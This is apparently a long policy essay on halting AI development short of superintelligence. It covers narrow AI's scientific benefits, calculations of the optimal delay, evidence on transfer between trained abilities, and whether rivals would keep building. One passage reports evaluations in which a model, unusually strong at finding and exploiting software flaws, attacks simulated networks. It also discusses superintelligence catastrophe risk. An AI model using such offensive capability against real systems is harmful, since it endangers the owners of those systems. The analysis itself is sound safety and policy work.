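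The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run a machine-learning model alongside its conventional one since February 2025. It still needs the conventional model because physics-based software turns readings from satellites and weather stations into the starting point for each forecast. The same kind of software filled gaps in the historical records used to train the machine-learning models.

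AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind system from June 2025, takes up to a million letters of DNA as input and predicts thousands of properties, such as how active a gene is in a given tissue. To estimate a mutation's effects, researchers run the system on the DNA with and without it and compare the results. By the company's account, AlphaGenome matched or beat the best rival systems on 24 of 26 tests of this kind. It is less reliable when the stretch of DNA that controls a gene is more than 100,000 letters away from that gene, and only experiments can show that a mutation causes a disease.

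Rentosertib, a drug designed with the help of AI, has been tested in patients. Software from Insilico Medicine identified a protein that seemed to drive idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and proposed molecules to block it. Chemists made and tested fewer than 80 of them. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres with a placebo. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so a larger trial has to confirm the effect. The company took about 18 months to get from the protein to a candidate drug. It took more than four further years to publish the trial, and faster AI design would not have shortened that time.

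These systems show that science can advance a good deal without superintelligence. But they come from fields with many measurements and an automatic way to score predictions. Researchers who want to know why people age, or which social programme will work, often have neither. People also chose the problem each system worked on, and they can't use a narrow system to find out whether they should have chosen a different one.

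### Using the models that exist

In *Engineering the future*, the ninth chapter of his essay Keep The Future Human, Aguirre says he thinks people "may lose surprisingly little" if they stop short of superintelligence. He argues that current models can already work out what most requests require, and that people have used only a small part of what the models can do. In his view, nuclear physics doesn't need an AI physicist, because it has human physicists who would do better work with better tools. He proposes that the US government fund a national programme of science with AI, run by its energy department and its main agencies for science and health research.

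He wrote this in March 2025, and models have improved considerably since. A halt today would leave people with much more unused ability than a halt then, so the argument from unused ability gets stronger each year. But a halt today would also leave people using more capable models, which his own criteria might place in the strictest category below his compute cap.

Aguirre says that cures for all diseases would take longer without superintelligence and calls this "a real cost". But he argues that such cures would be of little use after a global conflict or the collapse of society, and that it is safer to err toward waiting. If superintelligence turns out to offer something that tools can't, people can build it once they know how to control it, and almost everyone will still benefit. That is true if the delay lasts a few years, but over several decades a large share of the people now alive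 would die before the benefits arrived.

In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre expects AI tools to impersonate people, manipulate users who can't stop watching, take over many jobs within years, and help criminals who could never have hired a team of chemists. He considers these problems "probably manageable" as long as the tools stay comparable to the best systems of early 2025.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, agrees that narrow or less autonomous AI could in principle provide many of the same benefits as more dangerous systems. But he guesses that the trade-offs will "bite harder" than Aguirre hopes, and wants advocates of restraint to be open about them. The medical examples support his guess. A tool that designs molecules saves 18 months. A system that could reliably predict which drugs will fail in patients would save far more, but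 it would probably need a much broader understanding of the body than any narrow system has.

### Where the money would go

Supporters of a halt can also argue that it would speed up other fields for a while. AI's abilities are very uneven and depend heavily on the training tasks and data that developers pay for. The leading companies put much of their money, chips and expert labour into long programming tasks and automated AI research. If the law prohibited AI research, chip design and training in long-range strategy, the companies could build training tasks for biology or materials science instead. Hospitals and universities might also get computing power more easily, because without a halt, a company in the middle of recursive self-improvement would outbid almost everyone else for it.

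If only one line of AI research were halted, AI companies would stay in business and might become as rich as today's largest internet firms. They would therefore have less reason to resist this halt than to resist a general pause.

Advocates of this kind of halt hope for large gains from specialisation. They think that a model built by spending a frontier model's entire budget on biology might be ten to a hundred times better at biology than a general model of the same size. They also doubt that such a model would be good at AI research, because they expect training in one field to carry over only weakly to others. Nobody has measured the gain from specialisation, and whether the carry-over is so weak is disputed.

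Chips are easier to move from one field to another than experimental results are. A company could quickly switch a data centre to biology, but laboratories could still need ten years to collect the measurements it required. The company could pay for that work only if it still had the money. Investors have given AI companies enormous sums partly because they expect AI to do most human work. If a law ruled out the most ambitious version of that, some investors would probably take their money out of AI altogether rather than put it into materials science.

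Even if the money did move, the advantage wouldn't last, as people who make this argument concede. Without AI to improve AI, models would become generally less capable than they would otherwise have been, and progress in other fields would eventually fall below that of the unrestricted path. A simple calculation shows how long that might take. Suppose AI's usefulness to biologists doubles every year without a halt and every two years with one, but the halt immediately multiplies it by a factor b. The halted path then stays ahead for

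t = 2 × log₂ b

years. If b is 2, biologists are better off for two years, and if b is 10, for 6.6 years. These are invented growth rates, and if recursive self-improvement made the unrestricted path accelerate, both periods would be shorter.

The halt would also lead researchers to put more effort into a field with its own dangers. A model capable enough in biology to find cures could also help someone design a virus. The halt would not reduce this danger, though laws and institutions are better prepared for it than for a system that improves itself.

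### What general-purpose models add

Several recent research results came from general-purpose models rather than narrow ones. General-purpose models have also improved on the results of specialised systems in mathematics. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils, two specialised Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems. People had to translate the problems into a formal language for them, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, general-purpose models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six in ordinary language, within the contest's nine-hour limit.

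Olympiad problems have known answers, but Rodriguez noted that in 2026 AI also helped solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Someone who wants AI's help with open questions in mathematics therefore has a reason to want general-purpose models.

How far anyone can trust such results depends on the field. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language and have a simple program check every step, whether a person or a model found it. In biology, laboratories have to test a model's explanation, which may take years. Credit is also harder to assign. If scientists who have studied a question for years give a model their unpublished findings, its success may be largely due to them. The agents Salvaggio described, which tried to answer the questions behind unpublished NeurIPS papers, did the engineering well but chose poor hypotheses. General-purpose models are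 clearly useful in research, but there is less evidence that they can direct it.

A general-purpose model can also work inside a bounded tool. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, released in 2025, a language model proposes changes to a program. An automatic test scores the new versions, and the best ones go back to the model for more changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. It also made part of the training code for Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened their training by 1%. A halt on automated AI research would forbid using AlphaEvolve to speed up Gemini's training but would still allow using it to find better ways to multiply matrices.

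These models suggest that narrow AI would not be enough for science, but they don't show that science needs superintelligence, since none of them is superintelligent. How much a halt would slow science therefore depends on where it sets the limit. Under the MIRI draft, researchers could keep using existing general-purpose models but could hardly build better ones. Aguirre's much higher cap would let them build better models.

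*Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 piece by two Epoch AI researchers, argues that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary work throughout the economy, and only a small part by doing research. It starts with American output per hour of work, which grew by an average of about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Research paid for by companies contributed about 0.2 percentage points of this, and public research probably as much again, so all formal research accounts for about a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest from better management, experience and the spread of know-how.

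An American survey of occupations lists 14 main tasks for medical scientists. The researchers judged that AI could do only six of these by abstract reasoning alone, including only one of the five most important. The others involve handling samples, operating equipment or directing long studies. The researchers expect that by the time AI can do all of that, it will already have taken over a large share of other jobs.

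Their figure probably understates the value of research. When a factory buys a better machine, statisticians count the purchase as equipment, although someone had to invent the machine. A cure for dementia would be worth far more to people than its effect on output per hour. The Epoch AI researchers consider the objection that the data understate research, but answer that too many other things affect productivity for research to explain most productivity growth. They do agree that using AI to automate all research, and nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly economic growth.

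If most of AI's value comes from doing ordinary work, halting automated AI research would sacrifice less than its opponents fear. Halting the combination of autonomy with generality would cost the economy the most of the three halts, because AI that does a whole job has to handle many kinds of tasks and work for long periods without help.

### The cost of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of age and disease. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that anyone who wants to delay superintelligence has to count these deaths too. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, and works out the best time to operate. He considers only people alive now.

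His simplest calculation compares building superintelligence at once with never building it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that superintelligence kills everyone. Building it increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97.1%. This astonishing figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33.3%.

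Most people who favour a halt don't want it to last forever, so the more useful calculation asks how long to wait. Bostrom assumes that the risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and shrinks at a rate r as safety research advances. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ the rate afterwards. The delay that gives people the longest expected lives is

t = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

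and if the result is negative, they should not wait at all. Roughly speaking, another year of waiting pays as long as it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than the share of people who die in that year.

Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5%, because a constant death rate of 2.5% gives an average of 40 more years of life. But only about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, by Carlsmith's estimate, since most deaths come late in life. The table applies the formula to both rates and to one in between, assuming safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The 2.5% column agrees with Bostrom's results.

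| Initial risk of catastrophe | Best delay at a 2.5% death rate | At 1.25% | At 0.75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 6.6 years | 11.4 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 15.3 years | 20.1 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 19.7 years | 24.6 years |

The delays calculated with a 0.75% death rate are somewhat too long, because the death rate among people alive today would rise as they aged. Even so, someone who accepts Bostrom's reasoning and puts the risk at 20% could favour a delay of either months or about a decade, depending on how the formula uses the death rate.

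The speed of safety research matters as much. At an initial risk of 50% and Bostrom's death rate, the best delay is 9.4 years if research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. The best delay is only 1.7 years if research removes 90% a year, and zero if it removes 1%, because waiting would then reduce the risk too little.

The middle columns also show that if narrow AI and ordinary research halved the death rate from 2.5% to 1.25%, the best delay at 20% risk would rise from eight months to 6.6 years. Every treatment that arrives without superintelligence therefore makes waiting for it less harmful. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that if people became confident of a 90% fall in age-related decline within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years. He thinks AI just short of human level is unlikely to reduce death rates quickly, because medicines need long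 trials. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is over several decades, although his conclusion depends heavily on that likelihood. Narrow AI has so far come nowhere near halving the death rate.

In his more detailed models, Bostrom assumes that safety research will go fastest once developers have a finished system to study. The best strategy in these models is therefore often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it fully. A targeted halt would stop work before AGI. For Bostrom's plan to work, however, developers would have to recognise the right moment to pause and be able to do so under commercial pressure, with a system that might already be dangerous. He says the analysis doesn't settle what governments should do and warns that badly designed rules could slow useful applications without reducing the risk.

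Carlsmith uses the same kind of reasoning to defend restraint. He puts the risk of a civilisation-ending disaster from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year. If superintelligence would remove both that risk and the 0.75% yearly risk of death, waiting is worthwhile when it lowers the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year. The lower figure applies to people who care mainly about humanity's long-term future. He thinks safety research could easily achieve such a reduction for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

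The calculation also limits how much restraint one can justify. Carlsmith criticises advocates who would keep a halt in place even when the risk is 1% or less. If the risk is 1%, safety research can't reduce it by 0.75 percentage points a year for even two years, so someone who cares only about people alive now should accept superintelligence quite soon. Carlsmith also assumes that everyone obeys the halt and that governments end it at the right time, and he seriously doubts that a real halt would meet those conditions.

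Carlsmith calls it a glaring moral omission to ignore future people, as Bostrom's paper deliberately does. The usual case for delay gives them enormous weight. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* describes that case as treating the harm from later medicine as negligible compared with the loss of all future generations. Such a view can justify very long delays, but it means that the lives of people who are ill now hardly count in the decision. Carlsmith's estimate is more persuasive because it supports some years of delay whether or not future people are counted, as long as the risk is moderately high to begin with.

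By Bostrom's reasoning, older people should generally want superintelligence sooner than young people do, because they have less time to wait. Some older people disagree. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström replies that he is 58 and worries about being killed by AI before he is 65. He finds Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances. He may put the risk higher than Bostrom would, and if the risk is high enough, Bostrom's formula also implies that a 58-year-old should wait.

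### What "not required" can mean

Some progress is possible without superintelligence, as AlphaFold shows. Campaigners who say "superintelligence is not required" usually make the stronger claim that people could have most of the benefits they hope for without it. That seems likely for better forecasts, faster drug design and a good deal of office work. But much of this depends on general-purpose models, and some of it on agents, so the claim holds only if a halt leaves both in place at about their present level.

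Progress would probably be fastest with superintelligence, if people can control it. Neither Aguirre nor Carlsmith denies that a halt would delay some benefits. For many purposes a delay is only an inconvenience, but in medicine it can determine who benefits at all. If a treatment for ageing arrives in 2060 instead of 2035, most people who are 70 today will not live to receive it.

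## Why different research aims lead to the same abilities

A targeted halt leaves most AI research running, and some of that research may lead to the abilities the halt is meant to prevent. This capability convergence can happen in three ways. General methods may come to outperform specialised ones, so people who want a better tool for one field end up building general-purpose models. Training a model on one task may make it better at others. Dangerous abilities may also appear without anyone trying to create them.

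The difference matters to legislators because it affects what a law can achieve. If developers used general methods only for convenience, a law could make them use specialised ones. But if training carries over from one task to another, a law against particular training tasks will fail to prevent many of the abilities it targets. And if abilities appear without developers seeking them, a developer can break the law unintentionally.

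### Specialised and general systems at the Olympiad

The belief that general methods win is often traced to Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which observes that methods able to exploit more computation tend to beat those built on human knowledge. Sutton based this on 70 years of AI research and explained it by the falling cost of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have today's amount of computation. If that were true, building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways to make progress. But far more computation becomes available in little more time than a typical project takes, and methods that can use it then overtake those that can't.

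The International Mathematical Olympiad is a good test of this idea because it sets six new problems every year and asks for full proofs. Google DeepMind tried two specialised systems on it in 2024. AlphaProof searched for proofs in a formal language that a program can check, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof solved three problems, including one that only five contestants solved, and that AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither system could solve the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging.

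In 2025 the company instead used a version of its general-purpose model Gemini, which explored several possible solutions at once (Maginative, *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad*, 2025). OpenAI's model solved the same five problems and got the same score (Willison, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, 2025).

Two Chinese companies then claimed full marks in July 2026, Huawei with Celia and Xiaohongshu (RedNote) with dots-note-3.0. According to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and only seven of the 666 students got full marks. The investor Deedy Das also gave the problems to four other models and reported that all scored 42. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out that AI agents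 based on Claude graded his test, a difference that much of the press ignored.

| Year and system | Points out of 42 | Time | Human help | Who graded the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Minutes to three days per problem | Translation into formal language | Outside mathematicians |
| 2025, Gemini with Deep Think | 35 | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | No translation | The contest's graders |
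| 2025, OpenAI's model | 35 | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | No translation | Former medallists, for OpenAI |
| 2026, Celia and dots-note-3.0 | 42 | A fixed limit | Forbidden during the test | The contest's graders |
| 2026, four models in Das's test | 42 | Not reported | Not reported | AI agents |

The scores can't show that general training beats specialised training with equal resources, because the problems change every year and the later systems benefited from other progress. Huawei and Xiaohongshu have also not published enough for outsiders to compare the computing power or the number of attempts behind their results, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026). Google DeepMind's change of approach is stronger evidence, because the company had excellent specialised systems for these problems and within a year got a better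 result from its general-purpose model.

The two approaches were never entirely separate, though. AlphaGeometry 2 already contained a language model based on Gemini's design. The system could solve 84% of the Olympiad geometry problems of the past 25 years, up from 54% for its predecessor. Willison calls Google's 2025 entry a "custom research model", so it was not simply the chatbot that customers used. One of the four models in Das's test came from Axiom Math, a mathematics start-up, which suggests that specialists can still keep up.

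Medicine provides an older example, involving models that are now long out of date. In 2023, Microsoft researchers found that GPT-4, with carefully written prompts but no extra medical training, correctly answered about 90% of a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Google's Med-PaLM 2 had scored 86.5%. Med-PaLM 2 was also a general model, which Google had trained further on medicine, so the comparison tested the value of that extra training rather than the value of building a system for medicine from the start.

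Sutton's conclusion is about methods, and a general method can produce a narrow system. GraphCast learns from weather records instead of using the equations of physics, much as Sutton would have predicted, but it can only forecast the weather. Goldfeder and colleagues accept his lesson as one about methods. They expect researchers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but they expect the system to still benefit from concentrating on proteins. General-purpose models have done best against specialists where people can write both the problem and the solution as text. There is no comparable record of a language model overtaking AlphaFold or GraphCast at its own task.

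Sutton's explanation also implies that a cap on training compute would slow this form of convergence. If developers could no longer count on more computation, they would again have to rely more on human knowledge and specialisation to improve their systems.

### What training on mathematics does to other abilities

A law could forbid developers to train models on AI research tasks but allow training on mathematics. It would work only if training on mathematics mainly improved a model's mathematical ability.

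Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 freely available models that developers had trained to reason. For each one, they calculated how far its improvement in mathematics had spread:

index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics tests)

The index is positive if the model also improved elsewhere and negative if it got worse. Some models had positive scores and others negative, and the best predictor was the training method, ahead of the model's size or design. Models trained with reinforcement learning usually improved on other tasks, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate worked solutions, often lost abilities unrelated to mathematics.

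Because these models differed in many other ways, the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They took Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion adjustable numbers from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained copies of it only on the same mathematics problems. One copy imitated a larger model's solutions, excluding those with wrong answers. Another produced its own solutions and received a reward when the answer was right. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

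| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Medicine (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

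Both copies became much better at contest mathematics. But the copy trained by imitation got worse at programming and far worse at following instructions, while the copy trained by reinforcement learning improved on every test in the table. Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning had changed the model's internal representations less than imitation had. In mathematics, reinforcement learning mainly affected the model's use of logical words such as "But" and "So", while imitation also changed its use of many words that were irrelevant to the task.

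The headline figure exaggerates the effect. The researchers give the copy trained by reinforcement learning an index of about 80 for other kinds of reasoning, but most of this comes from the planning test, where the original model scored so low that any improvement looks large. Without that test, the index calculated from the published scores is about 15. The imitating copy improved nearly as much in planning, so part of both copies' gains may come from learning how to present an answer rather than how to plan.

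Even an index of 15 complicates the case for a selective halt. The model's programming score rose by 11 points without training on programming exercises, and frontier developers increasingly rely on the method that produced this gain. Researchers at the AI company Cohere also found in 2024 that adding code to the pretraining text improved models' reasoning in ordinary language by up to about 8%.

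Qwen3-14B had already been pretrained on a great deal of code and science before the experiment, so the mathematics training may have made existing abilities easier to use rather than created new ones. A network trained only on mathematics would have had no programming ability to improve. The result supports convergence among models that start with broad pretraining, but gives little reason to expect it in systems like AlphaFold. It also comes from one fairly small model, and the effect could be larger or smaller in frontier models.

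Developers who wanted a narrow mathematics model could train it by imitation and accept the damage to its other abilities. But a model that no longer follows instructions is a poor mathematics assistant, so few companies would do this unless a law required it. Lawmakers would also struggle to specify how much damage is enough, since even the copy trained by imitation improved in science.

### Abilities that developers did not seek

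In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the company "did not explicitly train" it for this. They attribute the ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and say that the improvements that make the model better at repairing security flaws also make it better at exploiting them.

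To test the model, Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report. Another copy of the model then judged whether the flaw was real and interesting. The researchers had each copy start its search in a different file to avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times.

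Using this procedure, the model found a flaw that people had overlooked for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. An attacker must also exploit the flaw, and the model improved more at this than at finding flaws. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Only a month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

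A small general improvement can produce a jump like this when an attack needs many correct steps in a row. Suppose an attack takes ten steps. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time succeeds in 0.6% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 93% of the time succeeds in 48%. A developer who measured only complete attacks would see almost no successes for a long time and then a sudden new ability, although the model had been getting steadily more reliable.

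*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, provides independent measurements. On expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to capture the whole network, and did so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Measured in steps, the advance looks much more gradual than in Anthropic's Firefox experiment.

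Mythos Preview failed another simulation, which involves industrial control systems, although it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network. The simulations also had no defenders or penalty for setting off alarms, so the AI Security Institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model for these attacks, but the institute tested only what the model can do, not how it was trained. The word "explicitly" also leaves room for training that helped indirectly, since programming exercises often involve finding and repairing faults, and pretraining text contains a lot of writing about computer security. Hacking is also close to programming, so this example gives no reason to think that a model that improves at programming would also improve at virology. But AI research is close to programming too. If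 ordinary improvements in code and reasoning can turn a model that almost never builds a working attack into one that often does, they could plausibly do the same for a model's ability to design and run machine-learning experiments.

This is a particular problem for laws that ban precursor capabilities. A company could test a model, find that it lacks the banned ability, and a few months later unintentionally build a successor that has it. The law could still require the company to test each new model and lock away any that has the ability. But by then the dangerous model would exist, and someone could steal it.

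### Removing a body of knowledge

If abilities always came together, nobody could remove one and leave the rest. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at the nonprofit EleutherAI, the AI Security Institute and Oxford University tried to do this with knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, and removed text on the dangerous subjects from the training data of some of them.

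Their full filter works in two stages:

1. A program searches each document for words from a list of technical terms. It passes any document with fewer than two of them, which clears more than 90% of the documents at almost no cost.
2. A small language model, which the researchers had trained on examples labelled by experts, reads the remaining documents and rejects those that deal with the dangerous subjects.

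The researchers also tried a stricter version that rejected every document the word list had caught. It removed about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of those in a shorter final stage of training. Running the small model took less than 1% of the computation used to train the main model.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with questions about related but harmless biology, to avoid working with dangerous material. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. The researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities such as general knowledge and common sense.

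The effect of filtering also lasted. Developers usually try to suppress dangerous knowledge after training, but others can often restore it with a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models still resisted learning it after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens, or pieces of text, about the forbidden subjects. Circuit breaking, an alternative that scrambles a finished model's processing of those subjects, quickly stopped working after further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles. The same training did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

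This is strong evidence that some abilities can be separated, but the experiment was limited. The models were small and weaker than others of their size, and the researchers tested them only with factual questions, not on whether they could plan or carry out laboratory work. Other ways of producing ignorance also worked less well. Adding false statements about the forbidden subjects to the training text often improved the filtered models' test scores.

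The most serious limitation was that the filtered models could still understand and use the missing knowledge when it was provided. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary with each question. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences held up when the models were both trained further and given the summaries.

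Filtering has also worked poorly at preventing unwanted behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss other experiments in which developers filtered out toxic text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies that a model can display without specific knowledge. They proposed this explanation to reconcile conflicting results and haven't tested it directly.

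### The case for specialists

People who doubt convergence can also point out that abilities remain very uneven. Huan and colleagues' reinforcement learning more than quadrupled the score in contest mathematics but raised the score in medicine by less than three points. Asharq Al-Awsat, reporting on the perfect Olympiad scores in July 2026, cites a study in which advanced models all scored below 10% on 25 unpublished research mathematics problems. Such gaps should be smaller if each gain spread to everything else.

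AI's weaknesses change quickly, however. AI also helped solve some long-standing mathematical problems in 2026, so a low score on one set of questions is a poor guide to what the next model will do. A law based on today's weaknesses would need frequent revision.

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that specialists will win for more fundamental reasons. One is the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem. In their version, a developer who spreads a fixed amount of energy E evenly over n tasks gives each task E/n, which approaches zero as n grows. A developer who concentrates on a few tasks can give each of them much more.

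The theorem covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern. But the problems people care about have a lot in common, and a model that learns to spot mistakes in proofs may not need to learn separately how to spot them in programs. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure. Otherwise they expect "negative transfer", in which tasks compete for space in the network and require conflicting changes to its weights. The damage that imitation did to the Qwen model looks like an example, but reinforcement learning on the same problems largely avoided it, so negative transfer does happen but isn't an unavoidable result of making a model more general.

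They also mention models that send each question to a different part of the network, and they think these models perform best because they specialise internally. This may be a good way to build AI, but it doesn't help a targeted halt, because anyone who has the whole model has all its abilities, whether those are in one part of the network or spread across many.

A language model that runs its own code and reads the error messages can often repair its mistakes. This weakens another argument, that language models are bad at long tasks because errors accumulate from step to step. Errors would rule out long tasks if they were frequent and permanent, but they evidently don't prevent some models from completing 32 steps of a simulated attack.

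Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, argues that human intelligence is general because brains can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have little of any of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They may be right, but to be superintelligent, a system only needs to outperform people at the tasks people do. Those tasks are a much smaller set than all possible problems, and they require many of the same skills.

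Their own alternative, an AI that can learn any important task, would not prevent convergence either. They would measure progress by how fast the AI learns, and they recommend that it build up general knowledge from unlabelled data and plan with an internal model of the world. A system that learned new tasks very well would have the most general skill of all, even if each copy worked on only one task.

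### Knowledge, skill and superintelligence

The evidence on both sides is consistent if specific knowledge is easier to remove from a model than general skill. Knowledge of how a particular virus spreads comes from relatively few documents, which a developer can leave out of the training data. But planning appears in recipes, court judgments and football reports, and programming relies on logic and careful checking, which a model can also learn from mathematics. To remove skills like these, a developer would have to discard so much training data that the resulting model would be of little use.

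The scores Huan and colleagues report roughly fit this view. Training on mathematics helped with programming and with science questions that require reasoning, but it helped little with medicine, which depends mostly on factual knowledge.

Superintelligence depends mainly on general skill. A system that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks has to handle tasks nobody prepared it for and discover things that no document contains, which a filter can't remove in advance. It could also look up much of what its developers had left out, as the filtered models did when given the right summary. Finding the right document is harder than reading it, so missing knowledge would still slow the system down, particularly where that knowledge is secret or comes only from laboratory practice.

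A government could use this distinction by making developers remove writing about how to build AI from their training data. If the biology result carried over, models would become worse at AI research, with little effect on their other users. This might hinder outsiders who want to use a public model to build a rival one. It would hinder a frontier laboratory much less, because the laboratory can give the model its own papers and code to read. Training on other fields can also give a model most of the skills that AI research requires.

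Filtering is therefore a promising way to keep specific knowledge from criminals, but a weak way to prevent superintelligence. Relying on developers' intentions doesn't help either. A company that works only on mathematics, to sell a mathematics product, may end up with a model that is better at programming and planning, even without commercial pressure to build agents or competition between countries.

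A more reliable boundary would be based on a system's training data. AlphaFold and GraphCast had no broad pretraining, and years of improvement have not enabled such systems to write software or make plans. Researchers could keep improving them during a halt with little risk that they would develop general abilities. For models that start from broad pretraining, a halt would have to limit their overall capability, whatever their developers want them for. That limit would also have to cover further training of existing models, because Huan and colleagues made a general model better at programming by training it only on mathematics problems.

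## Whether others would do the stopped research

A limit on general-purpose models binds only the developers subject to it. Many opponents of a halt argue that someone will build any technology that is useful enough, so a halt changes only who builds it and when. Sam Altman told the New York Times in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", deliberately echoing Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. The journalist Garrison Lovely quotes the remark in *Human-level AI is not inevitable*, a Guardian essay that he excerpts in his newsletter Obsolete. He says people inside AI laboratories commonly argue that if they hold back, someone less responsible will build the technology instead.

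### Discovery, rivalry and imitation

The argument combines a claim about discovery, a claim about rivalry and a claim about cost, and a halt affects each of them differently.

Scientists often make the same discovery independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. Suppose ten laboratories are independently looking for a method, and each would take 20 years on average to find it. If each laboratory's chance of success stays constant over time, the first success comes after two years on average. If nine stop, the average wait becomes 20 years. Stopping most laboratories can therefore delay a discovery for a long time, but is unlikely to prevent it permanently unless the rest stop too.

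Laboratories learn from one another, so if some stop, those that continue will progress more slowly. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, only four years after the United States, partly because spies had supplied the American design. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, thinks that Chinese AI progress largely builds on American progress, and that slowing the United States would therefore slow China too (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026, summarising a podcast interview with him).

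The claim about rivalry covers two races that Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes as barely controlled, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. A government can ease the race between its own companies by giving them all the same rule, since none then loses ground to the others, but no authority can impose a common rule on the United States and China. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that China is behind in both models and chips, and therefore gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up. The institute also thinks it is a mistake to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose capability and countries compete over the chips, factories and talent behind it.

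Whether rivalry makes a halt impossible depends on how dangerous each government believes superintelligence to be. Suppose a government values winning the race at +1, losing it at −1 and a catastrophe that kills everyone at −D. Let x be the probability that superintelligence causes the catastrophe. If the rival holds back, building it has an expected value of

(1 − x) − xD

which is positive only if x is below 1/(1 + D). With D at 10, the limit is about 9%. A government that puts the risk at 5% would build superintelligence even if its rival stopped, while one that puts it at 20% would prefer that neither side built it.

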